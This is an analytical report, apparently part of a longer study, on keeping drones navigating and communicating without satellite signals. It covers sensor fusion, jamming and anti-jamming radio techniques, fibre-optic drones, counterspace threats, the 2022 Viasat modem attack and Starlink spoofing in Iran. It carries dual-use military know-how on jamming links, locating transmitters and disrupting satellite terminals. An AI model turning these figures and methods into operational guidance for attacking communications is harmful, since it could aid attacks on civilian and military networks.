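Most of the magnetic systems tested in these flights use quantum sensors, which measure the field through its effect on atoms. Q-CTRL's sensor weighs about 70 grams. The atom interferometer, another kind of quantum sensor, measures acceleration and is much bulkier. It drops a cloud of very cold atoms and uses laser pulses to split and recombine each atom's matter wave. The resulting pattern depends on how fast the atoms accelerated relative to the instrument. The laser's wavelength and the timing of the pulses set the scale, so there is no mechanical part whose calibration can drift. But the measurements are intermittent, so engineers usually pair the device with an ordinary accelerometer and use the atoms to correct its bias, which makes *b* smaller in the drift formula.

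The same device can measure gravity, which varies slightly from place to place and can be matched to a map, as the magnetic field can. *GNSS-free quantum gravity-aided navigation and fine-scale marine surveying* (Everitt, White and colleagues, 2026), also from Q-CTRL, reports a test on a 29-metre vessel in the Coral Sea. After six hours and 83 kilometres, the position from the inertial system alone was off by 26 kilometres, and the track it plotted would have put the vessel aground. With gravity matching, the final error was about 4 kilometres.

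Australian Defence Magazine's *Q-CTRL demonstrates GPS-free quantum gravimetric navigation* (2026) repeats Q-CTRL's claim of one-nautical-mile accuracy. That figure applies only to the first 70 kilometres, and the error had more than doubled by the end of the test. The satellite-derived gravity map has little detail finer than about 11 kilometres, so a better map might help more than a better sensor. The test covered a single stretch of one route, on a ship moving at about the speed of a slow cyclist.

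Atom-based inertial units have also flown, on Boeing's test aircraft, and DIU prepared one for the X-37B spaceplane's August 2025 mission, according to DIU's *Advancing quantum sensing for the DoD from lab to orbit within months*. American programmes aim for complete gravity sensors of 10 to 20 litres, which is still too big for most small drones. The Belfer Center paper forecasts regular use on small platforms in five to ten years.

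### Combining measurements

Every method fails in some conditions, so navigation systems have to combine several. The usual tool for this sensor fusion is the Kalman filter. It predicts the position from the inertial sensors, with an uncertainty that grows over time, and corrects the prediction whenever a measurement arrives.

Suppose the inertial system puts a drone 1,000 metres east of its launch point, with an uncertainty (standard deviation) of 30 metres. A camera match puts it at 1,060 metres, with an uncertainty of 10 metres. The filter weights the two by their squared uncertainties:

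weight on the camera = 30² ÷ (30² + 10²) = 0.9

new position = 1,000 + 0.9 × (1,060 − 1,000) = 1,054 metres

new uncertainty = √((1 − 0.9) × 30²) ≈ 9.5 metres

The estimate moves most of the way to the camera's answer, and its uncertainty is slightly lower than that of either source.

A magnetic measurement with an uncertainty of 500 metres would get a weight of 0.004 here and move the estimate by about 20 centimetres. But if the drone had flown without corrections until its position uncertainty reached 5 kilometres, the same measurement would get a weight of 0.99 and cut the uncertainty to about 500 metres. A sensor this crude is worth carrying mainly for long stretches when nothing better is available.

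The filter also estimates speed, tilt and sensor biases. If successive fixes keep correcting the position in the same direction, the accelerometer is probably biased, and the filter can subtract that bias. A drone that loses its camera after an hour of good fixes will therefore usually drift more slowly than one that never had any fixes.

Most filters also check whether a measurement is believable. In this example, the two positions should typically differ by about 32 metres, the square root of 30² + 10². A filter that rejects differences of more than three times that amount would discard a camera match 200 metres away, which is more than six times the typical difference. If the camera instead matched the wrong street 80 metres away and still reported an uncertainty of 10 metres, the measurement would pass. Because the filter weights each measurement by its reported uncertainty, the estimate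 would then move 72 metres in the wrong direction.

### Falling back from one method to the next

A cascade is simpler. The machine tries its most accurate method first and moves to the next if confidence in the result is too low. The Belfer Center paper proposes the order camera, terrain, magnetic and finally inertial alone. This gives graceful degradation, in which performance falls step by step as conditions worsen. But a cascade shares the filter's weakness, because if the camera method gives a wrong position with high confidence, the machine won't try the others.

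Catherine Mignone, who wrote the paper, built a browser-based simulation called loc8 to demonstrate the idea. In the one run she reports, a simulated drone crossed 25 kilometres of Pratas Atoll, in the South China Sea, under complete cloud cover. It got a fix at 41 of 44 checkpoints (93%), with a median error of 21 metres. Terrain matching gave 31 of the fixes, magnetic matching gave 10, and the camera gave none. At the other three checkpoints, the drone had only its inertial estimate.

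These numbers mostly reflect what Mignone put in. The program gives terrain matching a 78% chance of success at each checkpoint and magnetic matching 88%. With the camera blocked, at least one should succeed about 97% of the time (1 − 0.22 × 0.12), and 41 out of 44 is consistent with that. The 21-metre error is smaller than the 28 metres assumed for terrain matching and the 95 assumed for magnetic matching, possibly because of luck or the way the program measures error.

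Pratas is also a strange choice of location, because it is a coral reef around a lagoon with one small, low island, and a real altimeter would have very little terrain to match there. Mignone describes the accuracy figures as targets, and she left sensor noise and enemy interference for later versions. The demonstrator illustrates how a cascade behaves, but it provides no evidence that one would work in the field.

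### The SPRIN-D challenge

Better evidence comes from a competition run by SPRIN-D, Germany's agency for disruptive innovation, at an airbase in Bavaria. Each team's drone had to follow a 9-kilometre course autonomously without satellite navigation, staying below 25 metres and avoiding obstacles. The organisers handed out the waypoints on a paper map half an hour before the start and banned reconnaissance flights. Of nine European teams, only three flew autonomously for more than 100 metres. Two of those drifted so badly that they reached at most two waypoints.

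Werner and colleagues, from the Czech Technical University in Prague, won. They say the hardest part for everyone was getting reliable odometry at all. Their solution was partly mechanical. They mounted the camera and inertial sensor together on the battery case, with soft blocks between the case and the frame to absorb propeller vibration. When this damping failed, drift rose sharply.

They then corrected the remaining drift with lidar. The drone built a small height map of its surroundings and marked the edges where height changed by more than 5 metres, mostly the outlines of buildings and trees. Software compared those edges with public elevation data. With edges, the drone did not need to know its exact altitude, and tall objects look much the same in the elevation data as they do from a low-flying drone. Some other teams tried matching satellite photographs, which proved very unreliable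 at that height.

Many places have similar edges, so the software also used a particle filter, which tracks a large set of possible positions. It moved each position according to the odometry, favoured those that matched the map, and took the centre of the largest cluster as its estimate. In a test before the competition, the team deliberately gave the drone a starting position that was 32 metres off, and the error fell to about 4 metres by the end of the flight.

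In the competition, the typical error with the correction was 6 to 11 metres, compared with 8 to 53 for odometry alone. The correction helped most when the odometry was bad, and slightly increased the error on the two of six flights where odometry was already accurate to 8 or 9 metres. The team had to estimate the true positions by hand from camera and lidar recordings, so differences of a metre or two mean little.

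The longest flight covered 1.4 kilometres at about walking pace. The team blames batteries for ending its flights of over a kilometre, but according to its own records, only one of the three ended that way. A software problem and a hardware fault stopped the other two. Apart from using some artificial smoke and water sprays, nobody tried to blind the drone's sensors. Six of nine specialist teams couldn't manage 100 metres in those conditions, so fitting a drone with the right sensors is only a small part of the work.

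### Keeping time

Cameras, terrain and magnetic or gravity maps provide position but not time. Without a satellite signal, the machine has to rely on its own clock, a mode called holdover. How much drift is tolerable depends on what the clock is for. The table shows how long a clock that drifts by one part in a billion, or 86 microseconds a day, would stay within tolerance if it was exactly right when the signals disappeared.

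| Use | Tolerable error | Time until the clock exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring distance by radio travel time to within 30 metres | 0.1 microseconds | under 2 minutes |
| Keeping mobile base stations synchronised | 3 microseconds | 50 minutes |
| Placing a missile moving at 1 kilometre per second to within a metre | 1 millisecond | 12 days |
| Finding position from the stars to within 10 metres | about 20 milliseconds | 8 months |
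| Placing a vehicle moving at 60 kilometres per hour to within a metre | 60 milliseconds | nearly 2 years |
| Checking Galileo's authenticated messages | 30 seconds | about 950 years |

Software that compares reports of vehicles could therefore run for months on a clock that becomes too inaccurate within an hour for the mobile network carrying those reports.

Real clocks also change speed with temperature and age, so the longer figures are rough. A cheap quartz crystal might be off by one part in a million, so it would reach each limit a thousand times sooner. It would exceed the base stations' limit in three seconds and the slow vehicle's in about 17 hours. A small atomic clock accurate to one part in 100 billion would keep the base stations synchronised for about three and a half days.

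A machine can also reset its clock by radio or over a cable to a better clock. A drone that has already found its position with a camera needs only the time, which it can get from one trustworthy signal from a satellite in a known orbit instead of the usual four.

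## How radio links are jammed and kept open

A data link is harder to jam than satellite navigation because its transmitter is much closer. An operator's 1-watt radio 10 kilometres away, like the 1-watt jammer in the earlier example, delivers a signal about 16,000 times as strong as a GPS satellite's. But a data link usually carries far more information than a navigation signal, so it tolerates less interference. The link also requires the machine to transmit, which an enemy can detect.

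### Why links fail suddenly

Interference makes a receiver misread some of the bits in a message. Grekhov, Kharchenko and Kondratiuk (2026), in *Deep Q-Network Based Resilient Drone Communication*, give the standard formulas for a simple radio. Here "noise" includes the jamming, and erfc is a function that falls very steeply as its input grows:

bit error rate = ½ × erfc(√(signal ÷ noise))

packet loss = 1 − (1 − bit error rate)^(bits per message)

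Packet loss is the share of messages that never arrive intact. The table applies the formulas to a 1,600-bit detection report and a 12,000-bit piece of video.

| Signal above noise | Bits misread | Reports lost | Video pieces lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 dB | 1 in 260,000 | 0.6% | 5% |
| 9 dB | 1 in 30,000 | 5% | 33% |
| 8 dB | 1 in 5,200 | 26% | 90% |
| 7 dB | 1 in 1,300 | 71% | over 99% |
| 6 dB | 1 in 420 | 98% | over 99% |

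The reports go from almost all arriving to almost none while the noise grows by a factor of only 2.5.

Error correction delays the failure but makes it more abrupt. If each report carried enough extra bits to repair two errors, the share of reports lost at 8 dB would fall from 26% to 0.4%, but at 6 dB it would still be 73%. Many radios also send data more slowly as conditions worsen, because slower signals are easier to read. The operator sees the video get coarser until the radio reaches its slowest setting, and if conditions worsen further, the link fails.

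Movement can make the failure more sudden. Suppose a drone flies straight from its operator towards a jammer of equal power 10 kilometres away. Halfway there, the drone receives both signals at equal strength. Two kilometres from the jammer, the jamming is 16 times as strong as the operator's signal, and one kilometre later it is 81 times as strong. The video is more likely to get through than the commands, because its receiver is with the operator, where the jamming is only about as strong as the drone's signal.

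### How a working link reveals its sender

An enemy with direction-finding receivers in two places can locate a transmitter by plotting the signal's direction from each and finding where the lines cross. A two-degree error at 10 kilometres shifts a line by about 350 metres, which is close enough to send a drone to look. Military Embedded Systems' *Resilient tactical communications for air and missile defense in contested environments* (2026), written by an executive at the communications supplier Cubic, warns that jamming can also push units onto less secure radios and expose them further.

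Transmitting with more power helps against jamming but makes the transmitter easier to detect. Ten times the power makes the signal 10 dB stronger and lets the enemy pick it up from about three times as far away. Transmitting for less time is safer. At 5 million bits per second, a detection report takes a third of a millisecond to send, while live video keeps the transmitter on continuously.

### Processing gain

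Spread spectrum protects a link by using much more bandwidth than the data need. In the direct-sequence version, the sender combines each bit with a long, fast code, and the receiver recovers the bits with its own copy of the code, as a GPS receiver does. The protection this gives against jamming is called processing gain:

processing gain = 10 log₁₀ (bandwidth ÷ data rate)

Spreading 10,000 bits per second over 10 megahertz gives a bandwidth-to-data-rate ratio of 1,000, or 30 dB. Sending video at 5 megabits per second over the same band reduces the ratio to 2, or 3 dB.

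The receiver still needs about 10 dB of signal above the remaining noise, as in the table. The slow link could therefore work against a jammer 100 times as strong as its signal, whereas the video link needs a signal five times as strong as the jammer. This 27 dB difference is a factor of 500 in power, or about 22 in distance, so a jammer that could cut the video from 22 kilometres away would have to come within one kilometre to cut the slow link.

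At 10,000 bits per second, a drone can send six detection reports every second but no usable live video, which is a strong reason to run the detection model on the drone. The drone can add a small cropped image of each important detection so that someone at the other end can check it. A 5-kilobyte crop would take four seconds to send, which is fine for a parked vehicle but slow for a moving one.

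Spreading also makes the transmission harder to detect, because its power is thinly distributed across the band. But it uses a lot of spectrum. Several machines can share a band by using different codes, though each one adds noise for the others.

### Frequency hopping

A frequency-hopping radio changes channel many times a second, following a secret sequence that both ends generate from a shared key. A jammer that covers 100 channels at once can put only 1% of its power into each, which gives the radio 20 dB of processing gain. If the jammer concentrates on one channel, it hits only about one hop in 100, and error correction or retransmission can usually recover the lost data.

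Both radios need clocks that agree to within a fraction of a hop. At 1,000 hops a second, two cheap quartz clocks whose rates differ by one part in a million would drift one hop apart in about 17 minutes. The radios therefore have to keep resynchronising with each other or take the time from GPS, which an enemy can also jam.

A reactive jammer detects each transmission and then jams that channel. If the path through the jammer is 3 kilometres longer than the direct path between the radios, the extra distance delays the jamming by only 10 microseconds. That is 1% of the time a radio spends on each frequency if it hops every millisecond. How well frequency hopping protects the link then depends mainly on how quickly the jammer can detect and respond.

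### What learning adds

Reinforcement learning is an alternative to a fixed hopping sequence. The software tries different channels, power levels and ways of encoding data, gets a score for how well each one worked, and gradually uses the high-scoring ones more often.

Using a learning algorithm to choose channels helps most against a jammer that follows a fixed pattern. Zhang, Wu and Hu (2025) simulated a ten-channel link in *Fast Adaptive Anti-Jamming Channel Access via Deep Q Learning*. Against fixed jamming patterns, pseudo-random hopping achieved about 65% of the possible throughput, and a standard learning algorithm achieved 97%. They then added a jammer that was also learning. Their own method, which predicts how busy each channel will be, reached about 95% when that jammer's strategy stayed fixed, but 70% when the jammer updated its strategy as often as the radio did.

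A radio that learns to favour good channels becomes predictable. *Model-Adaptive and Risk-Constrained Frequency Hopping Against Predictive Jammers* (Chen and Zhou, 2026) simulated 12 channels with one jammed at a time, so a radio hopping at random would lose about 8% of its hops. Against a random jammer, the paper's learned methods did no better than random hopping. A jammer that could predict the radio's choices hit a standard learning method 17% of the time. Capping the predicted risk of being jammed cut this to 11% but reduced throughput by about 4%. However, the simulated radio was given the probability that the jammer would attack each channel, which a real radio would have to estimate.

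Grekhov and colleagues trained a learning algorithm to choose a radio's frequency hops against a jammer that predicted each hop from the one before. The algorithm ended up hopping almost uniformly at random. They present this as an advance on conventional hopping, but a good secret sequence already looks random to a jammer, so the algorithm mostly reproduced the standard defence.

Learning may be more useful for choosing transmit power. *How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2025) simulated a reactive jammer on a single channel. The learning radio found a power level low enough to escape detection and chose an encoding to suit the weaker signal. It carried about three times as much data as a radio that always used full power, although that is an easy baseline to beat. Whenever the jammer moved closer, jamming rose sharply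 until the learning radio adapted.

An AI agent trained to avoid jamming can fail almost completely against a jammer unlike those it trained on. *Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting in Jamming Mitigation* (Davaslioglu, Kompella and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a simple jammer that swept through four channels in order. An agent trained only on a different, irregular pattern scored 0.08, on a scale where a clean channel could earn 2. An agent that had learned the sweep first and the irregular pattern afterwards also scored 0.08, because the second round of training had erased the first. A version that reserved part of its neural network for each pattern scored 0.83, though its results varied widely between runs.

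Small changes in what the radio senses can also significantly degrade a well-trained neural network, according to *DRL-Based Robust Multi-Timescale Anti-Jamming Approaches under State Uncertainty* (2025). An enemy can change what the radio senses by transmitting in the same band.

All the results for learned anti-jamming here come from simulations. They support adding learning to secret random hopping, with the random sequence kept as a fallback. With 12 channels and one jammed at a time, random hopping loses about 8% of its hops, so the radio should switch back to it if the learner keeps losing much more than that.

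### Directional antennas, relays and meshes

A directional antenna concentrates its signal towards the other end of the link and receives poorly from other directions, so a jammer off to one side has to come closer or use more power. The narrow beam is also harder for an enemy to detect. But the antenna gives little protection from a jammer in line with the other end. It also has to stay pointed at the other end, so a machine that has lost its position or heading may lose the link too. Narrow beams need large antennas. At 2.4 gigahertz, a common frequency for drones, a beam 10 degrees wide needs an antenna nearly 90 centimetres across. Higher frequencies allow smaller antennas, but rain and foliage block more of the signal.

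Relays shorten the distance each transmission has to travel. Halving that distance makes the received signal four times as strong, and a relay drone flying high can connect two radios that are below each other's horizon. However, a relay is another transmitter for the enemy to find, and if it is the only relay, losing it breaks the link.

In a mesh network, every radio can act as a relay, and when one route fails, messages take another. Military Embedded Systems describes such networks as "self-forming and self-healing". They work best when the jamming covers only part of the network. Every extra hop adds delay and another chance of loss. If each hop delivers 90% of messages and nobody resends the rest, 59% get through five hops. When all the radios share one channel, forwarding also uses capacity, because each message occupies the channel again at every hop.

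### Store-and-forward

A store-and-forward network keeps messages until a link becomes available. A drone can fly through a jammed area, save its reports, and send them when it comes out the other side. A short contact may be enough. A two-minute contact at 10,000 bits per second can carry 750 detection reports, but only a quarter of a second of 5-megabit-per-second video.

This method delays messages, so it can't be used to steer a drone and is risky for reporting moving targets. The drone also has to survive until it can deliver its messages.

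### Switching to another link

Armies plan for the loss of a link by listing substitutes in order in a PACE plan (primary, alternate, contingency, emergency). In *Beyond SATCOM*, written for the US Army, Logan and Heck (2026) recommend that units rehearse losing their satellite links and switching to tactical radios while one of their own teams jams them. They say units trained on poor connections consistently outperform those that rely on good ones, but give no figures. The substitutes usually carry less data, so software designed for the primary link also needs a mode that works on the slowest one.

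A radio link can switch bands automatically when it is jammed. Barajas, Jeardoe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Resilient Control Loops in Autonomous Vehicles Under Adversarial Jamming*, using a small wheeled robot driving around a one-metre square. A transmitter 2 to 4 metres away jammed one of the robot's two Wi-Fi bands with a single steady tone for five seconds. A receiver on the robot monitored the spectrum, and software decided when to move to the other band.

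The researchers timed the recovery from the alarm until the network responded again.

| Method | Average recovery time |
|---|---|
| Fixed alarm threshold, one Wi-Fi connection | 6.0 seconds |
| Learned detector, one Wi-Fi connection | 2.5 seconds |
| Learned detector, two connections always live | 0.141 seconds |

With one connection, the robot had to leave the first network before joining the second, while with two it only had to redirect its traffic. The slowest method took longer than the jamming lasted, so waiting might have worked as well. With the learned detector, the robot typically strayed 2.84 centimetres from its path using one connection and 0.60 centimetres using two. The robot moved at about 7 centimetres per second, but a drone flying at 20 metres per second would cover 50 metres during a 2.5-second outage and less than 3 metres during the shortest outage.

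The experiment is good evidence that keeping a second connection live saves time, but weak evidence about detection. Barajas and colleagues report no detection rate or false-alarm rate. They say the fixed-threshold detector took about 0.6 seconds to raise the alarm, matching their formula, but the formula gives 30 microseconds. The recovery times leave out the detection delay. Both connections also went to the same router, and the test didn't include a jammer that follows the robot from band to band.

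### Detecting the jamming

*O-RAN-Native Jamming Detection Under Network Heterogeneity* (Gopal, Cintrón and Rouil, 2026) provides better evidence on detection, from about 25 hours of recordings of a real 5G test network under real jamming. In the hardest recording, the jammer transmitted in bursts of random length. The researchers trained detectors on the earlier part of this recording and tested them on the end. The best conventional machine-learning model caught only 29% of the jammed samples, and the best deep-learning model caught 47%.

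Training on the other seven recordings instead raised both to about 98%, but one of those seven contained 18 hours of the same kind of jamming as the test. The learned detectors did worse on that recording when trained only on the others than when trained on part of it. More training data helped mainly when its jamming resembled the jamming in the test.

A simple statistical method that looks for sudden changes and missing measurements caught 96% of the jamming in the hardest recording without any training, but it also raised false alarms on about 18% of the clean samples across all eight recordings. A false alarm does little harm if switching links takes a seventh of a second, and much more if it takes six seconds, so an over-sensitive detector is more tolerable when the second link is already running.

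Learned detectors can sometimes recognize types of jamming that were not in their training data. *JaGNet* (2025), a detector for satellite-navigation receivers, detected two such types in every test window. It detected a third, a single tone, in only 78% to 80% of windows, but that tone also disturbed the receivers less.

### Optical links and fibre-optic drones

A laser link carries data through the air on a narrow beam of light, so radio jamming has no effect on it and an enemy outside the beam has little to detect. It can easily carry video, but fog, smoke, dust and hills block it, and both ends have to aim precisely. A beam that spreads by one metre per kilometre is only 5 metres wide at 5 kilometres, so it is hard to keep on a small, shaking drone.

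Fibre-optic drones avoid the aiming problem by sending the light along a cable that unwinds behind them. Because the cable carries full video, the detection model can run on a computer beside the operator. *Fiber Optic Drones* (Braszko, 2025), a US Army review, reports that these drones work in tunnels and behind thick walls, and that many can fly in the same area without their signals interfering. It also reports that the cables tangle less than expected, even in forests. But it relies partly on videos that soldiers post on social media, and soldiers are more likely to post hits than broken cables.

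A fibre-optic reel that gives a drone 10 kilometres of range weighs 1.5 kilograms, according to Forces News' *Ukraine and Russia deploy next level fibre optic drones*. At the same rate, 25 kilometres would take nearly 4 kilograms. Most Ukrainian units fly these drones 15 to 25 kilometres, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026), and RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026) mentions cables of up to 50 kilometres. The cable's weight makes the drones slower and easier to shoot down, the analyst Samuel Bendett notes in CEPA's *A new and more deadly drone on Russia's battlefields*.

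Even without a radio link, the operator isn't completely hidden. The cables leave a trail, and Braszko notes that the control equipment can leak a weak radio signal.

Supply also limits the use of fibre-optic drones. A Ukrainian drone commander told Ukrainska Pravda that the state directly supplies at most about a third of the fibre-optic drones that units need. Units get the rest through online marketplaces or buy them with unit budgets or soldiers' own money. 404 Media's *War and data centers are driving up the cost of fiber* (2026) reports that the drones are much less cost-effective than they were three years ago, partly because data centres are competing for the same cable.

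## Attacks on satellites and on the terminals that use them

A drone or boat beyond the reach of fibre and direct radio usually depends on a satellite link. A counterspace weapon is any means of disrupting, damaging or destroying satellites, their ground stations or their signals, and most never touch a satellite. An enemy can attack five parts of a satellite service, and how long the damage lasts depends largely on which part is attacked.

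| Part | What it does | Ways to attack it | How long the damage typically lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | Takes pictures or relays signals | Missile, laser, microwaves, another satellite | From seconds, for a dazzled camera, to permanently |
| Ground station | Connects satellites to cables | Missile, drone, sabotage | Months for a large dish, less if another station can take over |
| Control network | Commands the satellites and manages the terminals | Cyberattack | Hours to months |
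| Signal | Carries data between satellite and ground | Jamming, spoofing | Until shortly after the transmitter stops |
| User terminal | Connects a vehicle, headquarters or household | Cyberattack, spoofed GPS, a strike, seizure | Until somebody resets or replaces it |

Ground equipment is easier to reach than satellites, as Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, an American research group, pointed out in *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* (2026), a CSIS panel discussion. During the 2026 war, Iran destroyed large satellite terminals at the US Fifth Fleet's headquarters in Bahrain, according to The Space Review. Clayton Swope of CSIS thinks Iran also hit a ground station belonging to SES, a commercial satellite operator. It is unclear how much either strike disrupted American communications.

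### Weapons that reach orbit

The United States, Russia, China and India have each destroyed one of their own satellites in a test. Their anti-satellite tests have created 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris, of which 2,773 were still in orbit in 2026, according to the Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026). A one-kilogram fragment that hits a satellite at 10 kilometres per second releases about as much energy as 12 kilograms of TNT. Russia's missile test in November 2021 endangered the crew of the International Space Station, including its Russian members.

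Higher orbits are harder to reach. China's 2007 test hit a weather satellite in low orbit. GPS satellites are much higher, and many communications satellites are in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up. A Chinese launch in 2013 peaked at 30,000 kilometres, above the GPS satellites but below geostationary orbit. The U.S. Space Force infers in its *Space Threat Fact Sheet* that China may already have a basic weapon against satellites in higher orbits. The Space Force has an interest in stressing the threat, and Samson cautions that much of the public information on activity in orbit comes from the American government and American companies, which rarely discuss what American satellites do.

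A satellite can also attack another by ramming it, grabbing it or jamming it from close by. A jammer one kilometre away needs a millionth of the power it would need from 1,000 kilometres. In 2022 China's SJ-21 towed a dead navigation satellite into a disposal orbit, and it could presumably do the same to a working one. In May 2026 Russia spent a lot of fuel moving four military satellites close to a commercial radar satellite that belongs to the Finnish company ICEYE and supplies Ukraine with images. Swope said that they had entered its orbital plane. This lets them stay near it using little fuel, instead of crossing its path at high speed and separating again. Swope finds this threatening, but Russia may have wanted to eavesdrop or send a message instead of attacking.

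A ground-based laser can dazzle a satellite's camera while the satellite is overhead, or burn out the sensor at higher power. Vision models that search satellite images for targets would then get no new pictures of the area. Russia has supplied its Peresvet laser to five missile divisions since 2018 to hide their movements. CSIS's *Extending the Battlespace to Space* reports little public evidence, however, that Russia has used lasers against the satellites photographing its forces in Ukraine. A high-power microwave pulse induces currents in a satellite's electronics that can force its computer to restart or destroy its circuits. An attacker using either weapon may struggle to tell from the ground how badly the satellite was damaged.

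The United States suspects Russia of developing a satellite that would carry a nuclear weapon. Orbit has no air to carry a blast wave, so a nuclear explosion there would do its damage through radiation. X-rays would hit every satellite in direct view at once. Electrons from the explosion would then become trapped in the Earth's magnetic field and damage other satellites, including Russia's own, for months. As of May 2026, Samson knew of no test of the weapon, and the only recent news was that a satellite thought to belong to the programme was tumbling.

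### What restraint so far predicts

Countries at war have so far left each other's satellites intact. *The Counterspace Surge* (Samson and Brett, 2026) summarises a survey of 13 countries, which found that only non-destructive counterspace weapons are in use in active conflicts. Such attacks are frequent, with 161 cyber operations targeting the space sector in the war between Russia and Ukraine between February 2022 and March 2025. Some were clumsy, including one in which a pro-Russian group called for an attack on the satellite company ICEYE but gave its followers the address of a European Space Agency website.

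The survey covers five kinds of weapon: missiles launched from the ground at satellites, satellites that approach other satellites, electronic warfare, directed energy such as lasers, and cyberattack. An ordinary missile fired at a ground station is not among them, so the finding is mainly about restraint in orbit. The survey ends on 28 February 2026, the day the United States attacked Iran, so it leaves out the strikes on terminals in Bahrain.

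Samson thinks the fear of debris has deterred destructive attacks on satellites, because debris would threaten the attacker's own use of space. Russia probably had other reasons not to destroy satellites during the war in Ukraine. Ukraine owns very few, and most of those it uses belong to companies in NATO countries, so destroying one could have widened the war. Jamming also gave Russia much of what it wanted.

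These reasons would be weaker in a war between the United States and China, because the two would already be fighting each other and each would be using its own satellites to find and hit the other's forces. Chinese military writings stress disabling an enemy's communications and sensors early, according to a Pentagon report that CSIS quotes. Kari Bingen of CSIS expects large constellations to push attackers towards methods that affect many satellites at once, such as cyberattacks, debris spread through a whole orbital plane, a nuclear explosion, or strikes on ground stations.

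China had 1,506 payloads in orbit by mid-2026 and would lose many of them if low orbit became unusable. Swope worries more about Russia, which has less invested in space. Judging by past conflicts, a major war would probably begin with cyberattacks and jamming. Those conflicts are little help in predicting whether it would stay at that level, because none was between two states that each relied on hundreds of satellites.

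### The Viasat attack

Russia's invasion of Ukraine began with an attack on satellite modems. The American company Viasat provides broadband in Europe through KA-SAT, a single geostationary satellite. On the evening of 23 February 2022, hackers got into a management centre in Turin through its virtual private network (VPN), which lets staff log in remotely. From there they reached servers that showed which modems were online, according to The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents*.

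Early the next morning, the attackers sent genuine management commands to a large number of modems at once. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) explains that these commands overwrote data the modems needed to join the network. Between 40,000 and 45,000 modems went offline, but the satellite kept working. The attackers also used thousands of modems to flood the network with requests, which made it hard for other modems to stay connected or reconnect.

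Accounts of the attack still conflict. Gregory Falco of Johns Hopkins University told *Aerospace America* that there was no empirical evidence for the flood, since a wiped modem can't transmit. The flood could still have happened if it came from modems that the attackers had not yet wiped. Viasat wrote in 2022 that it had no evidence of attackers using its normal update process, but The Record reported that they delivered the malicious software from an update server. Viasat at first blamed a misconfigured VPN, but its security chief, Mark Colaluca, later said that nobody knew how the hackers had first got in.

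A factory reset could in principle restore a damaged modem, but Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements within five weeks, and thousands of modems never came back online. Operators also lost remote contact with about 5,800 German wind turbines, which kept turning. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Statement by a Foreign Office Spokesperson on the cyber attack* (2022) blamed Russia and said the attack was aimed at Ukrainian communications.

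The Viasat hack's effect on Ukraine's forces is disputed. Soon afterwards, Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, described "a really huge loss in communications", which many people took to mean military communications. He later said in Zero Day's *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications* that satellites were only the army's backup and that its land lines had kept working. Critics replied that land lines don't reach soldiers at the front, where Russia was also jamming radios. The Carnegie Endowment considers some effect on front-line units plausible but unconfirmed, and thinks conventional jamming contributed more to Russia's early advantage around Kyiv. If Zhora is right, Ukraine coped mainly because its primary link didn't depend on Viasat.

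### Starlink in Iran

SpaceX's Starlink provides internet access through roughly 10,000 satellites in low orbit. Iran bans it, but smugglers had brought in some 50,000 terminals by January 2026, according to an activist's estimate in Michigan Public (2026). On 8 January, during mass protests, the government shut down the country's internet. Starlink became one of the few remaining connections to the outside world, but users soon reported that it was failing too.

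A Starlink terminal aims a narrow beam at satellites that cross the sky in a few minutes, so it needs its own position and the time, which it normally gets from GPS. False GPS signals can therefore disrupt the connection even if nobody interferes with Starlink's own signal.

The best measurements come from a single Starlink terminal. *Iranian GPS spoofing targets Starlink terminals, new research shows* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) reports an analysis of its internal data by Nariman Gharib, an Iranian opposition activist and cyber investigator in Britain. The terminal was receiving 18 GPS satellites but had stopped using them to work out its position. This suggests spoofing, because simple jamming would have left it with few satellites or none. It switched to a less accurate method, and its beam pointed 1 to 1.2 degrees off target. It lost about 20% of its packets, compared with less than 1% normally,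 and never had a stable connection in 24 minutes.

Short messages can still get through a link that loses 20% of its packets. If each packet's loss were independent, sending a one-packet message three times would cut the chance of losing it from 20% to 0.8%. Live video leaves little time to resend lost packets. "You might be able to send text messages, but forget about video calls," Gharib said in Roulette and Bryan-Low (2026), *Musk's Starlink faces high-profile security test in Iran crackdown*. Similarly, a drone on such a link could probably send detection reports but not live video.

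Many news articles gave a much higher figure, 80% packet loss. It came from Amir Rashidi, a digital-rights researcher at the human rights organisation Miaan Group, who relied on anonymous users in Iran. IranWire's *Iran Disables Musk's Starlink Internet Network* reports that he put the disruption at about 30% at first and more than 80% by around 10 p.m. Militarnyi's *Persian Tales of a Thousand and One Starlinks* points out that Rashidi had said the 80% loss applied to "some areas". Other outlets often left out that qualification when they repeated the number. The exiled crown prince Reza Pahlavi also mentioned 80%, but he meant the share of contacts on Starlink who had lost access.

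Other estimates were lower. The monitoring group Filter.Watch reported losses of up to 40% in parts of Tehran, according to Euronews (2026). NasNet, a network of Iranian activists who support Starlink users, said losses in Tehran had fallen from about 35% to about 10%. These figures describe different places and times, so they can all be right, but none is a national average. The Space Review later reported disruption of up to 80% during the war that began in February, without citing a source.

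Volodymyr Stepanets, who has advised Ukraine's military on satellite links, doubts that Iran did much damage. He told Pultarova and Kim (2026, *Iran's Authorities Failed to Jam Starlink, a Lifeline for its People*) that the disruption was local and mostly affected Tehran and other big cities. By his estimate, even a large, specialised Russian jammer affects Starlink only in an area about 10 kilometres across. Covering all of Iran's roughly 1.65 million square kilometres would take some 21,000 such jammers, but covering Tehran's roughly 700 square kilometres would take only about ten. This fits activists' reports that the problems were worst in cities.

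Stepanets goes too far when he says that nobody has had noticeable success in suppressing a low-orbit network. Gharib's terminal was barely usable. Samson and Brett conclude that Iran briefly forced its population offline by spoofing Starlink terminals, although their summary gives no measurements and videos of the crackdown still got out.

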